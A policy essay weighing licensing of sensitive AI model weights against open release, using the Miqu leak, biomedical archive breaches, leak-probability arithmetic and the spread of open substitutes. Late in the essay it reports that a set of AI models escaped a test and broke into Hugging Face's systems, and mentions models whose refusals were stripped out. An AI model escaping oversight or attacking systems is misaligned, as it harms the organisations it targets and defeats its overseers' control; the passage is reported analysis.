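Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it from 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that it came from Mistral, a French developer, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it did. VentureBeat reported that he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer.

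Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 because it wanted to start working with a few customers quickly. Training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, so the customer had the weights for at most about four months before they leaked.

Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy and quantized it, rounding the weights to make the file smaller. Neither measure achieved much. Mensch knew that the leak came from a customer's employee, but he didn't say whether he had learned this from the watermark, and the customer may have admitted it. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users said that people had already converted the file back to a format suitable for further training.

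Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution", which became the discussion's title. He didn't ask for the model to be removed, and Mistral apparently had no plans to ask, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral probably never thought the model was dangerous, since it joked about the leak.

Mensch also described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". He had some reason to play down the leak, but if the description is accurate, the case provides little evidence about strict licenses. It does show that someone can leak a model without being after money. The threat of a $10 million claim may deter the customer's managers, but an employee who wants to share an exciting model online probably isn't thinking about the contract.

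There don't seem to be any public reports of a licensee leaking weights in 2025 or 2026. In the closest case, outsiders got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, apparently by working out where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). Despite the word "leaked" in the title, they reached a hosted model and did not obtain its weights.

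### Breaches at research archives

Two leaks are too few to estimate a rate. Archives of genetic and medical data have much longer track records, and their rules resemble those of a weight license. The archive checks a researcher, the researcher's institution signs a contract, and the researcher then often downloads a copy of the data.

NIH runs one such archive, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations and 42,292 approved requests up to July 1, 2018, a rate of about 0.1 percent. Many of the 38 were not the users' fault. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) includes a software bug that recorded a refusal as an approval, and several datasets that NIH had labeled with the wrong restrictions.

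At least seven approved users did research that NIH hadn't approved. Under a weight license, this would be misuse but not a leak. In at least three other cases, an approved user exposed data to unapproved people. One uploaded data to a sharing site, where three people without approval downloaded it. Another posted information about participants on a public website, and a third gave data to a journal's editors for peer review.

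NIH usually gave users who broke the rules a suspension of one to six months. The penalties weren't always well designed to encourage honesty. The user who uploaded data to the sharing site told NIH within 24 hours of noticing, as the rules require, and lost access for six months, while the user who posted data on a public website lost access for three. NIH later tightened its security rules, and since January 25, 2025, users have had to keep the data on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government cybersecurity standard, according to Dartmouth College's *dbGaP Data Management Process and Compliance Requirements*.

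UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, appears to have had many more breaches. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used its data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an April 2026 BMJ editorial. Some accidentally uploaded data to GitHub along with their analysis code, which journals often require them to publish. One exposed dataset contained the hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

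*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, by Oxford privacy researcher Luc Rocher, tracks 110 takedown notices aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. Rocher thinks UK Biobank sends the notices only as a last resort, to people it can't identify and probably never approved. Many of them may have copied data that an approved researcher had already exposed, so 170 isn't the number of breaches by approved users.

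### The listings on Xianyu

A more serious breach came to light on April 14, 2026, when an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. According to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers and found three that seemed to offer real participant data. In two of these cases, a hospital said that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank couldn't check these explanations independently.

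The sellers exported the records from UK Biobank's hosted platform, where most researchers have had to work since 2024. The platform blocks downloads of participants' records but lets users take away their results. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the records so that they could export them, and nobody screened the exported files. A licensor that puts its weights in a secure enclave could make a similar mistake by approving a program that lets users export files unchecked.

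UK Biobank traced the data by comparing them with what it had given each project, much as a licensor would use a fingerprint to trace leaked weights. In one case, a screenshot in the listing matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital then got from the seller matched a different project in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its collaborator, and said it might reconsider when the investigation ended. A licensor that relied on fingerprints could be just as unsure who had leaked its weights.

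Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank also banned the other two hospitals and, on April 23, closed the platform to every researcher, including thousands who had done nothing wrong. The platform was to stay closed until there was a way to check what users export. UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is also buying an automated system.

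The committee also found that about 700 institutions hadn't confirmed that they had deleted downloaded data after their agreements ended, despite reminders from UK Biobank. Some had probably deleted the data without confirming it. Still, the finding weakens the case for relying on a deletion clause when licensing weights. UK Biobank's contract already allowed it to audit deletion, and the committee told it to start doing so.

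### Where the comparison breaks down

In some ways, weights should be easier to protect than research data. Someone can overlook a small table in a folder of code and upload it by accident, but GitHub rejects ordinary uploads of files over 100 megabytes, and even AlphaFold 3's weights take up about a gigabyte. Part of a model is also usually less useful than part of a dataset, since a tenth of a model's weights usually won't run, while a tenth of a medical dataset can still harm everyone whose records it contains. A licensor with 20 licensees also has far fewer people to supervise than an archive with 22,000 users.

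But a leak of weights is harder to contain. NIH knew which three people had downloaded data from the sharing site, so it could ask them to destroy their copies. Meta had no list of the people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights. Far more people want a free chatbot than a table of coded hospital diagnoses. Özcan and colleagues also warn that misuse can spread almost immediately after a model's release. Fewer people would download a specialized virology model, but a single download by the wrong person might be enough to cause harm.

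A leaked model also becomes less harmful once better ones are freely available, whereas a person's genome stays sensitive for life. The archives are therefore more useful for showing how approved users behave (they share accounts and don't return deletion forms) than for estimating how often weights leak.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Even a small risk at each licensee adds up. Suppose each one has a probability *p* of leaking the weights in any year, independently of the others. The chance that one licensee gets through a year without a leak is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* licensees all get through *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

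If *p* is 2 percent, the chance of a leak within three years is 26 percent with 5 licensees and 70 percent with 20. All the rates in this table, including the 2 percent, are illustrative because nobody has measured the real one.

| Chance that each licensee leaks in a year | 5 licensees, 3 years | 20 licensees, 3 years | 100 licensees, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 26% | 78% |
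| 2% | 26% | 70% | 99.8% |

A licensor with 20 licensees could keep the three-year risk below 10 percent only if *p* were under about 0.18 percent, or one leak in every 570 years of holding the weights, which few organizations could show they achieve.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but licensees may use the same hosting company or the same faulty software. In the extreme case, either all 20 leak in a given year or none do. If *p* is still 2 percent, the three-year risk falls to about 6 percent, the same as for a single licensee. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one leak because the leaks coincide, and one public leak does nearly all the damage that 20 would. But putting every licensee with the same host could raise *p*, because a host that holds 20 copies is a more attractive target.

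Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose the licensor thinks it equally likely that every licensee has an annual risk of 0.5 percent or that every licensee has one of 3.5 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one leak among 20 licensees over three years is 57 percent instead of 70. That is the average of 26 percent in the low-risk case and 88 percent in the high-risk case.

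Differences between firms matter more in practice. Suppose 18 of the 20 licensees each have a leak risk of 0.5 percent a year and the other two each have a risk of 15.5 percent. The average is again 2 percent, and the chance of a leak within three years is about 72 percent, close to the original figure. If the licensor refuses the two weak firms, that chance falls to 24 percent. Removing two average firms from the original 20 would have lowered it only from 70 to 66 percent. If the licensor can identify the riskiest applicants, refusing them therefore reduces the chance of a leak much more than refusing applicants at random.

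### Leaks nobody reports and licenses that held

Both model leaks became public because someone posted the weights on a popular website. A spy or a competitor would have kept quiet, so the known leaks are probably the less dangerous kind, made by people who wanted an audience. UK Biobank was already paying a company to watch the internet for its data, yet its controls missed the listings on Xianyu. The independent expert who reviewed the case thought UK Biobank might not have learned of the sale without the tip-off.

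The number of licenses that have not led to a leak is also unknown, because such contracts are usually private. Two leaks would be a terrible record for ten licenses but a fairly good one for 2,000. Cloud companies hold other developers' weights to serve their models, apparently without a public leak, but there is no published count of those copies either.

One developer's record of no leaks would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If 20 licensees held a model for three years without a leak, the true risk could still be close to 5 percent a year for each of them, because at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no leaks. Ruling out a risk above 0.5 percent a year with the same confidence would take about 600 licensee-years without a leak, such as 100 licensees for six years. No single developer of a sensitive model is likely to have that many, but several could pool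 their figures without naming any licensee. NIH's figures for dbGaP are incomplete, but they at least include both violations and approvals.

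## Licensing compared with open release

A weight license can last for years without a leak and still prevent very little misuse if people can download a similar model elsewhere. A fair test is to compare what would happen if the developer published the sensitive model's weights with what would happen if it licensed them to a few organizations. The benefit of licensing is preventing misuse that would happen only if the weights were published, while the drawback is losing the beneficial work that people would have done with open weights but can't do under the license.

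Nobody has measured in a controlled study whether licensed models are misused less than openly released ones, and probably nobody could. Researchers would have to publish some dangerous models and license others at random, then count misuse that mostly happens in private. Comparing existing open and licensed models doesn't work either, because developers restrict the models that worry them most. If people misused licensed models more often, that might only mean that developers had correctly identified which models were riskier.

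That leaves indirect evidence, and much of it concerns substitutes, meaning openly available models that can do roughly what the licensed model does.

### How soon AlphaFold 3 had substitutes

AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented case of other developers reproducing a restricted model. Google DeepMind published the paper on the model in May 2024 without the code or weights, and offered only a website where scientists could make a limited number of predictions. Scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the work, and the company promised to release the software within six months, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress. The company had a commercial interest to protect, since its spin-off Isomorphic Labs uses the model to discover drugs.

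MIT News reported that the restriction "kicked off a global race" to build a version that companies could use. HelixFold3, a Chinese version for noncommercial use, was released by August. Chai-1, whose weights anyone could download, followed in the autumn. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), Google DeepMind began giving its weights to academics on November 11, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint on Boltz-1 nine days later.

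According to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, a handful of researchers, most of them PhD students, built Boltz-1 in four months. They needed far more graphics processors than their laboratory had, and got them from the US Department of Energy and later from the drug company Genesis Therapeutics. The MIT Jameel Clinic, where they worked, describes Boltz-1 as the first fully open model to reach AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The team released the weights, the training code and the data under the MIT license.

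A fully open equivalent therefore appeared about six months after the original paper, and a rougher one after about three. The earlier date matters more for misuse, because a noncommercial clause won't deter someone planning a crime. Open models have since kept improving. By early 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had an open model that beat AlphaFold 3, according to Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026).

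Google DeepMind's license for the AlphaFold 3 weights is still in force. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (November 2026) notes that the weights are available only from Google DeepMind. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, the company would have spent two years restricting access to weights that an attacker could easily do without.

This model was unusually easy to reproduce, though. The paper described the method, a public database held the protein structures, and drug companies badly wanted the result. A level 4 model in NTI's scheme, trained on its developer's unpublished experiments with dangerous pathogens, would be harder to reproduce, and few respectable laboratories would hurry to publish an open version. On the other hand, Boltz-1's developers said their biggest challenge was scale, which wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a small model like RoseTTAFold.

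### How many high-risk biological tools are already open

The best survey of biological AI tools in general is the Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe produced in 2025. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the assessors found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They scored 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case.

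According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of the same name, eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 percent) are fully open source. Licensing can't restrict those eight because their weights are already public. It could restrict the other five, provided that no open tool does the same job.

The index doesn't settle whether the open Red tools can substitute for the closed ones. An open tool for designing proteins can't replace a closed one that designs viral vectors, even if both are Red. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the assessors didn't disclose which tools they rated, so outsiders can't check for overlap. It also describes availability as one of the things the index assesses, along with capability and maturity. An open tool may therefore have rated higher partly because it was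 open, in which case eight out of 13 overstates how much of the dangerous capability is already public. With only 13 Red tools, a few ratings can also change the result noticeably. If the assessors had rated two of the open tools Amber instead of Red, the open share would have fallen from 62 to 55 percent.

Two other findings are unfavorable for a licensor. The developers of the 57 tools are in 24 countries, so a careful developer in one country depends on the choices of developers in 23 others. Most of the 57 had appeared within 18 months of the research, so a tool with no substitute today may have several before its first license comes up for renewal. RAND is building a successor to the index that will track new tools continuously and keep the more detailed assessments for trusted government users. Access to it would be very useful to a licensor, which needs to know when its own restrictions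 have become pointless.

Access tiers for new data, like those that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, could slow the development of substitutes, because developers would lack the kind of data that the makers of Boltz-1 could download. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a RAND researcher, also called for tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse.

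### How long a general model stays ahead

Several groups have measured how far the best open general-purpose models trail the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for hacking skills in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attack. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

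Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 to be close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general capability at four months in the first part of 2026. In October it put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*).

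AISI had warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Judging by Epoch AI's October figure, that jump didn't give closed models a much longer lead. The open models also cost less to use. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

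If a developer licenses a leading general model for three years, it should expect a comparable open model to appear after about six months. For the remaining 30 months, the license would restrict access to something people could get elsewhere.

However, the first six months may matter much more than their length suggests. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software in month three is safer in month seven, when attackers get an equally good open model. The lag helps less with a model that can help design biological viruses, because six months isn't long enough to develop, make and distribute a vaccine.

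### What people have done with open models

If open release led to a lot of misuse, one might expect clear evidence of it by now. There is some for image models, including the nonconsensual sexual pictures that led to the San Francisco lawsuit. Most of the evidence for language and biological models is of potential rather than actual misuse.

A study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys illustrates the difference between licensing and open release. Over 293 days they looked for open language models running on computers that anyone on the internet could reach, and found many with few or no safeguards, which left them vulnerable to criminals, Dawan Africa (2026) reported. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, cites the study as evidence that hackers are already exploiting thousands of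 models for scams and worse. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and Dawan Africa's more cautious account is probably closer to what the companies could observe, since finding an exposed server doesn't show that anyone has used it for crime.

Altered models have become more common. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 language models whose refusals were removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Some people use them for good reasons, such as security research or simulating attacks for police training. Others have described worse purposes on cybercrime forums and in an extremist chat room. This evidence is anecdotal, and better evidence is hard to get because the models run on private computers, where nobody can count the requests.

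Open models are easier to test. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hazardous tasks in hacking and biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI reported in October that the next version, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Both results make misuse more plausible, but neither shows that misuse has occurred.

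Criminals also seem to like hosted models. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model. Google's threat researchers found that some "private" models sold to criminals were commercial services with a different front end. Both findings are reported in a blog post by Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection. Forum mentions are a crude measure, since people also mention ChatGPT to complain about it. But the finding makes sense, because people can use a hosted model immediately, without hardware to run it on.

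This evidence is biased in favor of open models. A company that hosts a model can see misuse and publish reports on it, as OpenAI does, while the publisher of an open model cannot see how it is used. Even if misuse were equally common on both, hosted models would account for nearly all the documented cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some of the people OpenAI catches use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so OpenAI cannot see part of what they do.

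Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models hadn't happened yet, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They have a point, because we can learn almost nothing about the effects of dangerous open models from the years before open models could do anything dangerous. By AISI's measurements, open models didn't match the hacking ability of the best closed models of early 2026 until the middle of that year, so we have only a few months of relevant experience. The lack of a disaster is somewhat better evidence that older, weaker models are safe, since millions of people have had them for years.

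### A formula for the misuse that remains

A simple model shows how substitutes, leaks and bad licensees combine. Set the misuse that open release would allow at 1. Let *s* be the share of misusers who have a substitute, *L* the chance that the weights leak, and *q* the rate of misuse through licensees compared with open release. Misuse through licensees includes misuse by dishonest staff and by front companies that passed the checks.

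The misusers with a substitute carry on as before, which accounts for *s*. The rest, 1 − *s*, need this particular model. If the weights leak, they get it and do everything they would have done under open release. If the weights don't leak, which has probability 1 − *L*, only the fraction *q* of their misuse happens. The share of misuse that remains under a license is therefore:

*s* + (1 − *s*)(*L* + (1 − *L*)*q*)

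If *L* is 26 percent, the earlier figure for five licensees over three years at an annual risk of 2 percent each, and *q* is 2 percent, the bracket containing *L* comes to about 0.27. If only 10 percent of misusers have a substitute, about 35 percent of the misuse remains, so licensing prevents about 65 percent. If 80 percent have one, licensing prevents only about 15 percent.

The share prevented can also be written as (1 − *s*)(1 − *L*)(1 − *q*), which is easier to work with. This table keeps *q* at 2 percent. The other leak chances also come from the earlier table, where 7 percent is for five licensees at 0.5 percent a year and 70 percent is for 20 licensees at 2 percent a year.

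| Chance of a leak | 10% of misusers have a substitute | 50% have one | 80% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 82% prevented | 46% prevented | 18% prevented |
| 26% | 65% prevented | 36% prevented | 15% prevented |
| 70% | 26% prevented | 15% prevented | 6% prevented |

Better security helps a lot in the left-hand column and hardly at all in the right-hand one. When 80 percent of misusers have a substitute, even a perfect license, with no leaks and no dishonest licensees, would prevent only 20 percent of misuse, so a licensor in that position shouldn't spend millions on enclaves and inspections.

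Small changes in *q* don't matter much either. If twice as much misuse came through licensees, so that *q* was 4 percent, licensing would prevent 64 percent in the first example instead of 65. Whom developers approve still matters, because a careless licensee also raises *L*, which lowers the share prevented far more.

All these inputs are invented, and the formula's simplifications push the answer in different directions. The formula assumes that any leak happens on the first day of the license, but some leaks would happen as late as the third year. If the risk is constant and misuse is spread evenly over the three years, leaked weights would be in circulation for about 14 percent of the period on average. Using 14 percent instead of 26 percent raises the share prevented from 65 to 76 percent when *s* is 10 percent, but only from 15 to 17 percent when *s* is 80 percent. A secret leak would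 also enable less misuse than the formula assumes, because most misusers would never hear about it.

Substitutes also take time to appear. For a general model, *s* might be close to zero for the first six months and close to 100 percent after that, which averages about 83 percent over three years. The right-hand column is therefore more realistic for general models on long licenses. The left-hand column may apply for much longer to a specialized model built on private data.

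The formula also treats every case of misuse as equally harmful. Suppose the 10 percent of misusers who have a substitute are the most capable ones, such as state laboratories, and would cause 60 percent of the harm. Licensing would then prevent only 29 percent of the harm, although it would still stop 65 percent of the cases. But if states already have their own models and don't plan to start a pandemic, while a few reckless amateurs would start one, licensing stops the people who would cause the most harm.

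### What honest users lose

Licensing also has drawbacks for people with good intentions. Toh and Jain, who favor tiered access, say open weights allow private use on local machines, versions for neglected languages and fields, reproducible research, independent audits, and less dependence on a few companies. AISI adds that a provider can't change or withdraw an open model that somebody's work depends on, and that some safety research, including its own, needs the weights.

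The economic benefit of open release is about as hard to measure as misuse. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so they used related figures. One was a European Commission estimate that open science in general was worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy. Almost none of that value comes from the few models that anyone would want to license, so the estimate is little help in working out the economic cost of restricting them.

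AlphaFold 3's restrictions hurt drug companies the most, since they couldn't use the model at all. Academics had to wait six months for the weights. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Boltz-1's lead developers, thought that excluding companies also hurt research, because they use such models in ways more directly tied to making drugs, and developers can learn from that use how to improve the models.

Substitutes also reduce these losses, since honest people can download them. Suppose that open release of a model would do $100 million of harm through misuse and $300 million of good, and that 10 percent of both honest and malicious users have a substitute. Suppose the developer's licenses and hosted service preserve 90 percent of the good for honest users without one. Licensing then prevents about $65 million of harm and loses $27 million of good, for a net gain of $38 million. If 80 percent of users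 have a substitute, it prevents about $15 million of harm and loses $6 million of good, for a net gain of $9 million. A licensing program that costs $10 million to run is clearly worthwhile in the first case but not quite in the second.

The result depends heavily on how well the developer serves honest users. If its licenses and hosted service preserve only 70 percent of the benefits, licensing loses $81 million in benefits in the first case and is worse than open release. A developer that licenses the weights to five favored companies and offers nothing to anyone else may easily do more harm than good, even if the weights never leak.

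Criminals may also benefit from substitutes sooner than honest users. In August 2024, a drug company couldn't legally use HelixFold3, but a criminal could have used it immediately. Many organizations also have rules against using Chinese models, a restriction criminals presumably don't face.

### The case for openness

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open weights at that time, or to rule out restricting them in the future. The finding was based on the models of 2024, so it doesn't support either side in an argument about current models. NTIA's advice to keep measuring the gap between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway", remains more relevant.

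The main statement of the case for openness is now *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 on NVIDIA's website. The 25 original signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. By early August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed within days, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with the skeptics on July 22. Google signed too, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only one of the three big closed-model companies that had not signed.

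Many of the letter's arguments are economic. Its signatories want universities and small companies to be able to build on advanced models without paying leading developers' prices, and they expect competition to spread the gains. These are good reasons to publish most models, but they are weaker for a model that designs viruses, because few small businesses need one.

The signatories' arguments about safety bear more directly on licensing. They admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also think that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers will find and fix problems that a developer misses.

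An incident that same month illustrated the case for open release. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models. The hosts' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's closed models that had escaped from a test.

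Hugging Face added that this wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and a licensed model could serve that purpose as well as an open one. But a license helps only organizations that applied in time. A small company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night can download an open model before morning, while a licensor might need weeks to check its application. Licensors could reduce this problem by approving incident-response firms in advance, since most small companies would hire one anyway.

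Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter three days later. In his reply, Anthropic denies having asked for a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei doubts, however, that broad access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, because someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that the question can be settled with evidence for each model.

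Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, and Anthropic sells access to a closed one. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. But Amodei's argument about biology doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and it seems right for the narrow class of models that could help start a pandemic. The letter's signatories have a stronger case on hacking tools, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws if they get it early enough.

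The argument that open release allows outside scrutiny is also stronger for some problems than for others. When a volunteer finds a flaw in open-source software, the developers publish a fix, and users install it to stay safe. If a volunteer finds that an open model can design a dangerous virus, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the virus will keep the old one. Developers also cannot rely on leaving hazardous data out of training, because this may not protect a model for long once other people can fine-tune the weights.

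Licensing allows some scrutiny. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, a paper by outside researchers, tested whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different types of chip. The researchers published their inputs, outputs and code without the weights, and anyone who qualifies for the weights can repeat the work. But the licensor decides who qualifies, so a company could turn away its harshest critics. An independent body could reserve a few licenses for researchers whom the developer doesn't choose.

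### Where excluded users go

Some advocates of openness argue that restrictions push AI use out of sight rather than stopping it. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case in *The Open-Weight Paradox* from the perspective of countries that can't train leading models. If Western developers close their models, he expects users in those countries to turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody checks for misuse.

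His evidence is suggestive but comes from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced NVIDIA chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organizations had prohibited. People do get around controls on chips and office software, but a virology laboratory that was refused access to a model's weights might not, since it has a reputation and funding to protect.

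Displacement could still make licensing backfire. Suppose a developer refuses 500 honest laboratories and they all adopt an open model with no safeguards. They won't misuse it, but their demand, their bug reports and perhaps their money will help the open model's developer improve it, which will also benefit people who do misuse it. Something like this happened with Boltz-1, which was built for the people whom Google DeepMind excluded from AlphaFold 3. In the formula, a stricter license can therefore raise *s*.

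Gomes, however, distinguishes restriction alone from restriction with what he calls "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services with subsidized access. He expects these to keep more of the activity where someone can audit it, although people determined to avoid oversight will still leave. A weight license is one such alternative for those who qualify. Cheap hosted access would give most honest laboratories that don't qualify little reason to seek an unmonitored model, so a rival developer offering one would have fewer customers.
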